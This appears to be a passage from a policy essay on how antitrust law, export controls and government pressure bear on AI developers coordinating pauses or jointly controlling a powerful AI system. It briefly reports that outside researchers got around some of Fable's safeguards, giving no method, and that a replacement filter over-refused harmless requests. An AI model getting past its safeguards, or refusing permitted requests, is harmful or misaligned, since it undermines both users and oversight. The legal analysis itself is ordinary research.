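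Two Supreme Court decisions stand in the way of a joint pause. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) concerned limits that the NCAA, the main governing body of American college sport, set on how many football games each college could televise. The Court wrote that courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to condemn agreements to limit output, but it applied the more lenient rule of reason because colleges must agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, to offer college football at all. The NCAA lost even under that standard. AI developers would struggle to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, since each can build and sell models without its rivals' help.

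In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would produce shoddy and dangerous work. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Act, because so many products can cause serious harm.

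The engineers' case may be the bigger obstacle, because it applies even under the rule of reason. Developers could not defend a pause just by showing that it made the world safer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. A court might accept that argument, but the engineers could have made a similar one about people who cross a bridge without having hired its designer.

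### From sharing test results to pausing

Developers can exchange testing methods, vulnerabilities and accounts of incidents at fairly low risk, because courts normally judge such exchanges under the rule of reason and the exchanges help companies make better products. The risk rises when developers also reveal commercial information, such as their release plans. For example, a developer can warn rivals that its new model can write malware without revealing much about its business, but if it adds that it will therefore hold the model back until March, rivals learn that they can compete less hard until then.

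*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models in 2025 for fear that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Officials have given them some reason for caution. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted to make sure that companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

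Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies can share signs of a cyberattack, or defences against one, without violating antitrust law. The Act would presumably cover a warning about hackers who were using a member's model. Felstead thinks it might also cover some AI safety research, but he recommends an explicit AI exemption because the wording is unclear.

Common standards usually survive the rule of reason too, provided that members do not use them against competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, learned that a private standards association might approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to give the steel makers antitrust immunity, even though many state and local governments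 routinely adopted the association's code as law. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also risk antitrust liability if its founders wrote a standard that only they could meet.

Enforcing a standard against outsiders is legally riskier than writing one. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers tried to stop copying by refusing to supply shops that sold the copies. It inspected the shops, fined its own members for disobedience and ran its own tribunals. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) the Court ruled the boycott illegal and did not accept the harm done by copying as a justification. The Court called the guild "an extra-governmental agency", a description that would also fit a consortium with joint authority. Courts have since narrowed the per se rule against boycotts. But if members that own data centres refused to rent chips to developers who rejected the consortium's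 standards, they would be doing much the same as the guild, and those developers would need the chips far more than the shops needed the dresses.

A pause is harder to defend because the members would agree not to develop or release products. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme. A developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, the developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They then study the capability and look for ways to control it, and they resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

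Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, which carry very different legal risks:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This is fairly safe because there is no agreement.
- **A pausing agreement.** The developers promise one another to pause when a model fails. A court could treat this as a plain limit on output and condemn it under the per se rule.
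- **A common auditor.** Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, as it would under a direct agreement.
- **A pausing law.** The government requires developers to test their models and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities, so the companies have nothing to agree on.

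For a pause to work without a law, developers must commit to stopping, tell one another when a model fails, let somebody verify that they have stopped, and accept consequences if they cheat. As Felstead points out, these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The inspections and penalties that make cooperation rational in Askell and colleagues' analysis would be a plaintiff's best evidence. Developers could keep the terms vague to reduce the legal risk, but then they couldn't rely on one another.

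In 2018, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival instead of competing with it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but helping the rival would presumably require its consent. Felstead thinks that keeping the promise might therefore amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions have already filed an antitrust suit over the developers' talk of slowing down. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and hope to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide.

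The suit makes a single claim, under Section 1. Its theory, according to Levine (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, is that subscribers pay for a company's best models and for steady improvements. If competitors agree to improve their models more slowly, the same monthly fee buys less than it would have under competition. The plaintiffs call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They want treble damages and an injunction to end the alleged agreement.

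The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. They treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and the same-day endorsements from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as the acceptances. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, describing an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July, and cite OpenAI's confirmation that it had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

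An illegal agreement need not be secret or signed. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a group of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as addressees and demanded limits on cheap repeat showings. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy without direct proof that they had discussed the demand with one another. Each knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan depended on all of them. The Buist plaintiffs make a similar argument, based on an essay and some social media posts instead of a letter. But the distributors changed how they did business, and the plaintiffs have yet to show that any developer slowed down because the others had promised to.

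The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's statement that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as proof that he knew the conduct was risky. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs take this as evidence of intent, but it could equally mean that OpenAI would start with steps that need no exemption, such as admitting outside evaluators. Treating every request for legal guidance as an admission of guilt would also discourage companies from asking.

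The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, lobby for regulation or ask for an exemption, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They object that the companies took a "shortcut" and chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

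The suit has two serious weaknesses. First, the companies do not seem to have agreed on anything definite. Altman committed OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators, according to the complaint, but nobody named a rate or a date. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, because competitors may behave alike without conspiring.

The plaintiffs' other weakness is proving injury. They concede that the effect on products has not yet appeared, since models take months to develop, but they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives. To award damages, a jury would have to compare today's models with the ones that fiercer competition would have produced. The request for an injunction is stronger on this point because it requires only a threatened injury. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can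 demand the companies' internal messages about those weeks of talks, which may be more specific than the essay.

When Levine updated his account on October 3, the court had not certified a class and none of the defendants had responded to the complaint. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is on December 23.

Even a suit that fails can discourage cooperation. Felstead observes that a developer's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, further class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials decide. That lawyer may well advise against an arrangement that a court would eventually uphold.

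### The request for an exemption

Developers have sought more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the bid "moat-digging," implying that the companies want to keep competitors out.

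Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had made the same objection three days after Amodei's essay appeared. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He reasoned that the regulations would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, and that the companies already in it could then stop competing with one another.

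This is a good objection to a broad exemption, but a weaker one to a waiver that covers only conversations about safety, since developers can exchange test results without stopping anyone from entering the market or competing hard within it. The administration also values the rivalry. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said Americans were "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

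Some members of Congress have been more willing. Earlier in the year, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill while lawmakers were still negotiating it, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But in September, the Buist plaintiffs pointed out that Congress had still enacted no exemption.

Critics of the companies' market power also distrust the request. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" and propose a structure for AI safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington.

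In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether rivals who agree to slow down for safety should get special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another said that the engineers' case arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all, and that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses.

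The experts were anonymous and the Chamber did not say how many answered, so their answers are not a measure of professional opinion. But their reluctance is notable because they were not defending the status quo in AI. One wanted the government to regulate developers in advance, arguing that the companies had already shown they lack the incentives to protect the public. On that view, an exemption would give the job of protecting the public to the wrong people, even if the law could be rewritten to permit it.

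### The lawful routes

Miller points out in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the developers have options besides the waiver under debate. These options protect different things, and most offer little protection for a pause.

The quickest option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. During the pandemic the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days, so officials can move quickly when they want to. A letter could reasonably reassure developers about joint testing or a common auditor. But it would not bind a court, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, so the Buist plaintiffs could have sued despite one. The antitrust division, which would issue the letter, also changed hands in the summer, when Associate Attorney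 General Stanley Woodward took direct control, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

New guidelines would cover more companies. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into what should replace them. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work, and he wants the agencies to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Ferguson may be receptive, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. But the old guidelines, issued in 2000, mainly reassured collaborators who together had no more than 20 per cent of a market, and a consortium of the leading developers would have far more. New guidelines could be more generous, but courts would not have to follow them.

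The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which began as a 1984 law on joint research, has the advantage of binding the courts, which must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members have notified the agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not three times as much. Developers could use the NCRPA for joint testing and safety research, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, through an open process with a time limit and a right of review. Since 2004 the NCRPA has also protected organisations that develop standards, though not the companies that take part in them. The new Standards Authority might therefore qualify while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic remained exposed to treble damages.

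The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers the strongest protection now available. Section 708 lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between competitors when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Federal officials supervise the meetings, and companies that act within the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims.

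The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in August 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate to get more equipment to hospitals during the pandemic. Using the Act to pause AI development would instead hold production back, and there is no clear precedent for that. The argument would be strongest for a short pause after a discovery that obviously threatens national defence, such as a practical attack on widely used encryption. It would be much weaker for an open-ended limit on capabilities.

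Developers may also ask the government for restrictions. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that railways could campaign together for laws against their trucking competitors, even if they wanted to destroy those competitors. AI companies can therefore lobby jointly for a mandatory pause, and the Buist plaintiffs do not object to that. This protection for lobbying does not allow the companies to begin slowing down together while they wait for the government's answer.

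A statutory duty would solve most of the problem. If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed a certain threshold, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. In June, Felstead called this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A law would protect the companies less if it left more decisions to them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. The Court denied the board immunity because no state official actively supervised it. A state such as California therefore could not make a developer consortium lawful simply by giving it an official title.

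Approval from government officials is no substitute for a legal exemption either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that the government had known about their scheme and encouraged it. The Court replied that they would have gained no immunity even if government employees had "winked at" it. The White House Accord is fairly safe from antitrust challenge because its main promises concern each company's own internal controls. But if the signatories used their regular meetings to agree on how fast to train their models, the president's signature on the Accord would probably not help them in court.

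### European law

An American exemption would not protect the developers in Europe, where they also sell their models. EU competition law can apply to agreements that affect the European market, wherever companies make them, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" as examples of illegal conduct. An agreed limit on how fast capabilities may grow would closely fit that description.

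The Commission has punished companies for this kind of agreement. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they avoided competing to do so by agreeing on the sizes of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

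This was the first time the Commission had condemned a cartel purely for limiting technical development, without price fixing or market sharing. AI developers could reply that the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas a pause would hold back one that endangers it. That moral difference is real and would matter to an exemption, but both agreements limit technical development. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank and discussions of quality standards for the fluid. Common test methods for AI models seem closer to this permitted cooperation.

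European law differs from American law in having a general exemption written into the treaty. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- its restrictions are indispensable to that benefit;
- it does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

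The Commission once used this exemption for an agreement to stop making products. In the late 1990s manufacturers that together sold nearly all of Europe's washing machines agreed to drop their least energy-efficient models. The Commission approved the agreement because buyers would save on electricity, and because it estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The manufacturers remained free to compete in other ways, including on price and brand.

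Members could defend a joint slowdown on similar grounds, but with more difficulty. They would have to show that less restrictive measures, such as common tests, could not achieve the same safety, and put a value on avoiding a disaster that may never happen. A pause of a few weeks on one type of model, after a failed test, might qualify. A general limit on progress would be much harder to defend, since developers compete mainly on progress. The EU's competition chief said in September that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, which suggests that the EU may not welcome a slowdown. A senior American official said at the same time that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

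### Control over a single system

Pausing and releasing products are commercial decisions, so antitrust law deals with them readily. Joint authority over a world-altering system would extend to noncommercial uses as well. For example, a developer might want to lend its hacking model to an intelligence service. If it must ask four competitors and they refuse, those competitors have agreed to deny a customer a product. They may be right to refuse, but they may also want the contract for themselves, and a court would probably treat their veto much like the dress designers' boycott.

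If the developer wanted to use the model itself to disable another country's networks and the other companies forbade it, Section 1 would probably not apply, because no customer would lose a product and no market would become less competitive. Section 1 would probably not apply if the group voted to launch the attack either, though other laws would certainly matter. Antitrust law therefore restricts a consortium most tightly over ordinary products and hardly at all over decisive uses, where people outside the companies have the most at stake. A ruling that the companies had not violated antitrust law would not establish that they had any right to make these decisions.

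A merged project would face a different obstacle, the Clayton Act of 1914, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A merger of the five leading developers would clearly violate it, so Bostrom's version has the government waive enforcement. Once the merged company lawfully existed, however, its board could decide how to use its system without conspiring with anyone. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a lawful joint venture between two oil companies could set a single price for its petrol, as any other company could.

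A looser consortium would not get this benefit just by setting up a shared board. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), 32 football teams argued that they acted as one business when they licensed their logos through a jointly run company. The Supreme Court disagreed because the teams still competed with one another and owned their own brands. Developers that kept their own models and customers would be in a similar position.

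The developers could instead own one exceptionally powerful system together and keep competing on everything else. In the closest precedent, *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railways jointly owned every practical way for trains to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. The Supreme Court let them keep their combined system on condition that they admit any other railway on fair terms. That condition was sensible for bridges, but applied to a dangerous AI system, it would require the owners to share access with every competitor that asked. To keep others out lawfully, the consortium would probably need an exemption from a government, which could set its own conditions.

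## Could host governments take over the consortium's authority?

A host government can already give a developer orders that the other consortium members cannot cancel by a vote. The United States used this power against Anthropic twice in 2026. A government could also ask for a say in the consortium's decisions in return for exempting it from antitrust law, but it can give orders to a developer without such a bargain.

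### What American officials can order

The Defense Production Act can shield competitors from antitrust claims, but it also lets the president compel them. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government can, and routinely does, require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers. It can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate the company's services on whatever conditions the president thinks national defence requires. Officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

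It is unclear whether the Act could force a developer to drop its limits on how customers use a model. If the limits exist only in a contract, officials can argue that they want the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably supports that argument. If removing the limits required retraining the model, the order would look more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly cover. Few executives would want to test the question by refusing an order, because wilful disobedience is a crime.

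Suppose a consortium voted to forbid a use, and the president then ordered the member that owned the system to allow it. That member would have to break either the consortium's rules or federal law. If it obeyed the order, the Act would bar the other members from claiming damages for that choice. The president's power to give such an order depends on Congress renewing the Act, which was due to expire in December, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026).

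Export controls can take effect even faster. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends technology abroad. According to Lawfare, an "is informed" letter imposes this requirement on a single company immediately, without public comment. The department's "deemed export" rule also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

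A procurement ban stops agencies and their contractors from using a supplier's products on government work. Secrecy orders restrict what a company can disclose. The FBI, for example, can demand customer records and forbid the company to mention the demand. In 2008 the US government sought fines of $250,000 a day to make Yahoo hand over users' data, and the public learned of this only in 2014. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials block the publication of a patent application, but a developer can avoid that by not applying for a patent.

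Developers also need chips and electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that governments allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. The United States does not ration chips at home, but a data centre needs a grid connection and often a pollution permit for its gas turbines, so even a local official can delay it.

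Officials may not have to use any of these powers. The NSA reportedly sought a pause in cryptography research simply by asking, and companies that need contracts and permits have good reason to take such requests seriously.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By early 2026 the US military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Anthropic had put its models on classified networks. Anthropic's contracts did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept that term.

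Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never publicly applied to an American company. Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI and that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

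Lawfare reported that the administration dropped the first threat and chose the designation and a government-wide ban. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the same time, and xAI had reportedly already accepted the terms for classified work. The government therefore needed only one developer willing to sell and did not have to overrule the developers as a group.

Hegseth issued the designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down in August as unconstitutional retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her remark that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

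Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when a federal appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The statute covers the risk that somebody may "manipulate" an information system to "deny" or "disrupt" its operation. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts, but the majority thought motive was irrelevant. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the department unsure that it would work when needed.

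The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA, an industry association that agrees with her, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes ordinary contract terms risky for any contractor.

The ruling would be a bigger problem for a consortium than for a single company. If a company can be a supply chain risk because it openly enforces its own contract, then a company whose competitors can veto how the military uses its system probably is one too. A shared veto could give the government a lawful reason to exclude every member.

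The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because of its record in three similar cases since 2018. Anthropic has also withstood the exclusion, with revenue still growing fast in the quarter when it lost the case. A procurement ban gives a government fairly little leverage over a developer with many private customers.

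### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

The government's second move against Anthropic threatened its private sales as well. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

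Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary but threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including a rival's, could find the same software flaws. The company was defending its own product, but it also says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

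The Commerce Department let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then, 18 days after the letter, Anthropic had responded by training a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refused more harmless requests. The letter had also led it to promise the government expanded early access to major new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research.

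Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented because it targeted people who merely use a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asked whether a company that answers a foreigner's prompt has "exported" anything. The order ended before any court could decide. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no review was necessary.

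Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Members of a consortium would test one another's models much more often than developers do now, and each serious fault they found could give a government grounds to step in. That may be good for safety, but information that members share with one another may also reach the state.

### Chinese developers

A Chinese developer would find it even harder to refuse its government. The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires the company to support that organisation's activities. Some of these organisations mostly run study sessions, while others have a say in senior appointments and strategy.

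China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it. The law also tells the agencies to respect people's rights, and officials cite this when foreigners object. But a company that thought an agency had exceeded its powers would have no independent court to protect it.

The Chinese state also buys shares in technology companies. In 2021 a state-owned entity bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it one of three board seats. State-backed funds have invested in Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. In 2020 regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group's $37 billion stock market listing two days before trading began, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

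Beijing does not make every decision for these companies. When Z.ai and DeepSeek publish a model's weights, both the company and the state give up control over who uses it. But when a consortium votes on a decisive use of its AI system, the other members should assume that the Chinese government controls a Chinese member's vote. That vote could still be valuable to them as a check on the US government.

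### The lesson of SWIFT

SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative, shows what can happen to a private body that everyone relies on. A group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded it in Belgium in 1973 to carry payment instructions across borders. A large American bank was then promoting its own network, and the founders wanted a shared system partly so that no single bank's network would dominate. More than 11,000 institutions now use SWIFT.

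After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began demanding records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia, which held copies of messages from around the world. SWIFT complied in secret but negotiated some limits. For example, analysts could search the data only for terrorism investigations, and SWIFT's staff could stop a search. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and Belgium's privacy regulator found that SWIFT had broken European law. SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe would no longer pass through Virginia. But in 2010 the EU agreed to let the Treasury keep requesting data, with European officials checking each request.

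States have also used SWIFT to cut off other countries' banks. In 2012, while the US Congress was considering sanctions on SWIFT itself, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. SWIFT reconnected many of them after the 2015 nuclear agreement. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, but the EU stayed in it and forbade European companies to obey the renewed American sanctions. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway, calling the step regrettable but necessary for the stability of the financial system. In 2022 it disconnected major Russian banks under a new EU regulation.

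The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known explanation of this pattern in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect where everyone else already is. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). A state with a hub on its territory can do this only if it also has agencies and laws capable of using the hub.

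A successful developer consortium would be a hub of this kind. Its host government could learn what foreign ministries and companies asked the system to do, or cut off their access. Washington already has much of this power over five competing developers, but shared keys and a single list of approved users would make it easier to use. Neutrality did not protect SWIFT, and a consortium with five American members would lack that neutrality from the start.

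### When the state needs the firms

Companies influence governments too. Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials while they prepared an executive order on AI security, which Trump signed ten days before Lutnick's letter. Its influence over policy did not protect Anthropic from a sudden order.

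People also move between governments and AI developers. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until 2024, joined OpenAI's board that year. In 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from OpenAI and Meta as part-time lieutenant colonels. Such people help officials and engineers understand each other, but an official who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to fine it.

The consortium's strongest source of influence over host governments would probably be their dependence on it. In 2022 Ukraine's armed forces relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and Musk, a private citizen, in effect vetoed an attack on the Russian fleet by refusing a request to extend coverage to Crimea. By contrast, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Anthropic's Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon moved to other products.

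The Pentagon could act because it had other suppliers. If every capable developer belonged to one consortium, threatening to buy elsewhere would be useless, and officials would have to give in or force the consortium to comply. They might also hesitate to punish the consortium for unsafe conduct while their armed forces depended on it.

### Possible defences

A consortium could recruit members in several countries so that no single government could command them all. This would help only if the foreign members held something that the American members could not replace, and at present the most capable models are all American. The June order also shows that if a member in Paris needed access to a model in California, the Commerce Department could block that access with a letter while the American members carried on.

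Keys held abroad offer better protection, at least against misuse. If using the system takes *k* of *n* keys, a government that can command *h* of the key-holders can force a use if *h* is at least *k* and block one if *h* is at least *n* − *k* + 1. With five American members and a four-of-five rule, the US government could do both. Under a six-of-nine rule like the one in Forethought's plan, a government would need to command six key-holders to force a use but only four to block one. If no government could command more than three, none could do either alone.

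Such keys must belong to people whom the host government cannot compel. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft challenged the demand and won on appeal. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American providers to comply with such demands for data they control, wherever they store it. Storing a key in Geneva would therefore give an American company very little protection.

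Keys also protect only the copy they lock. The government could order a member to keep an unlocked copy, or to train a similar model with the same staff and chips. Keys can't stop a government from cutting off the electricity either. That power would help if the system had to be shut down, but the government could also use it to disable a system that other countries relied on.

Public disclosure makes it harder for governments to apply pressure in secret. Anthropic announced Lutnick's order the same day, Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and members of Congress were demanding answers by June 18 (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The controls ended on June 30, though Anthropic's concessions may have mattered more than the publicity. Anthropic was also lucky that it could speak. In 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide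 access to encrypted backups, and the law forbade Apple to confirm the order. After the order leaked, the US government pressed Britain to withdraw it.

Courts can help, but they may be slow. Lin suspended the first designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, by the dates in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In April, the D.C. court refused to suspend the second. MeriTalk quotes the court as reasoning that the company faced only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while the government needed to secure AI during a war. The Pentagon had ordered its staff on March 6 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline passed on September 2, more than three weeks before the court decided the case.

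A company can therefore recover from a wrongful ban if it eventually wins in court. But if a government forced a developer to let it disable another country's networks, a ruling six months later would come too late to prevent the damage.

### Oversight or capture?

One could object that none of this is a sinister takeover, since Americans elected their government and not the developers. When the D.C. court refused to suspend the designation, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that "military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief", not to a technology company (quoted by CGTN (2026)). Amodei agrees with him about military operations.

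The objection is largely right. A consortium that could defy every government would be worse than one that obeyed an elected government, because nobody could remove its leaders. A refusal to sell also has a greater effect when every company joins it. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, so Anthropic followed its conscience without deciding the policy. If a consortium of every capable developer had refused, it would have vetoed a lawful policy of an elected government.

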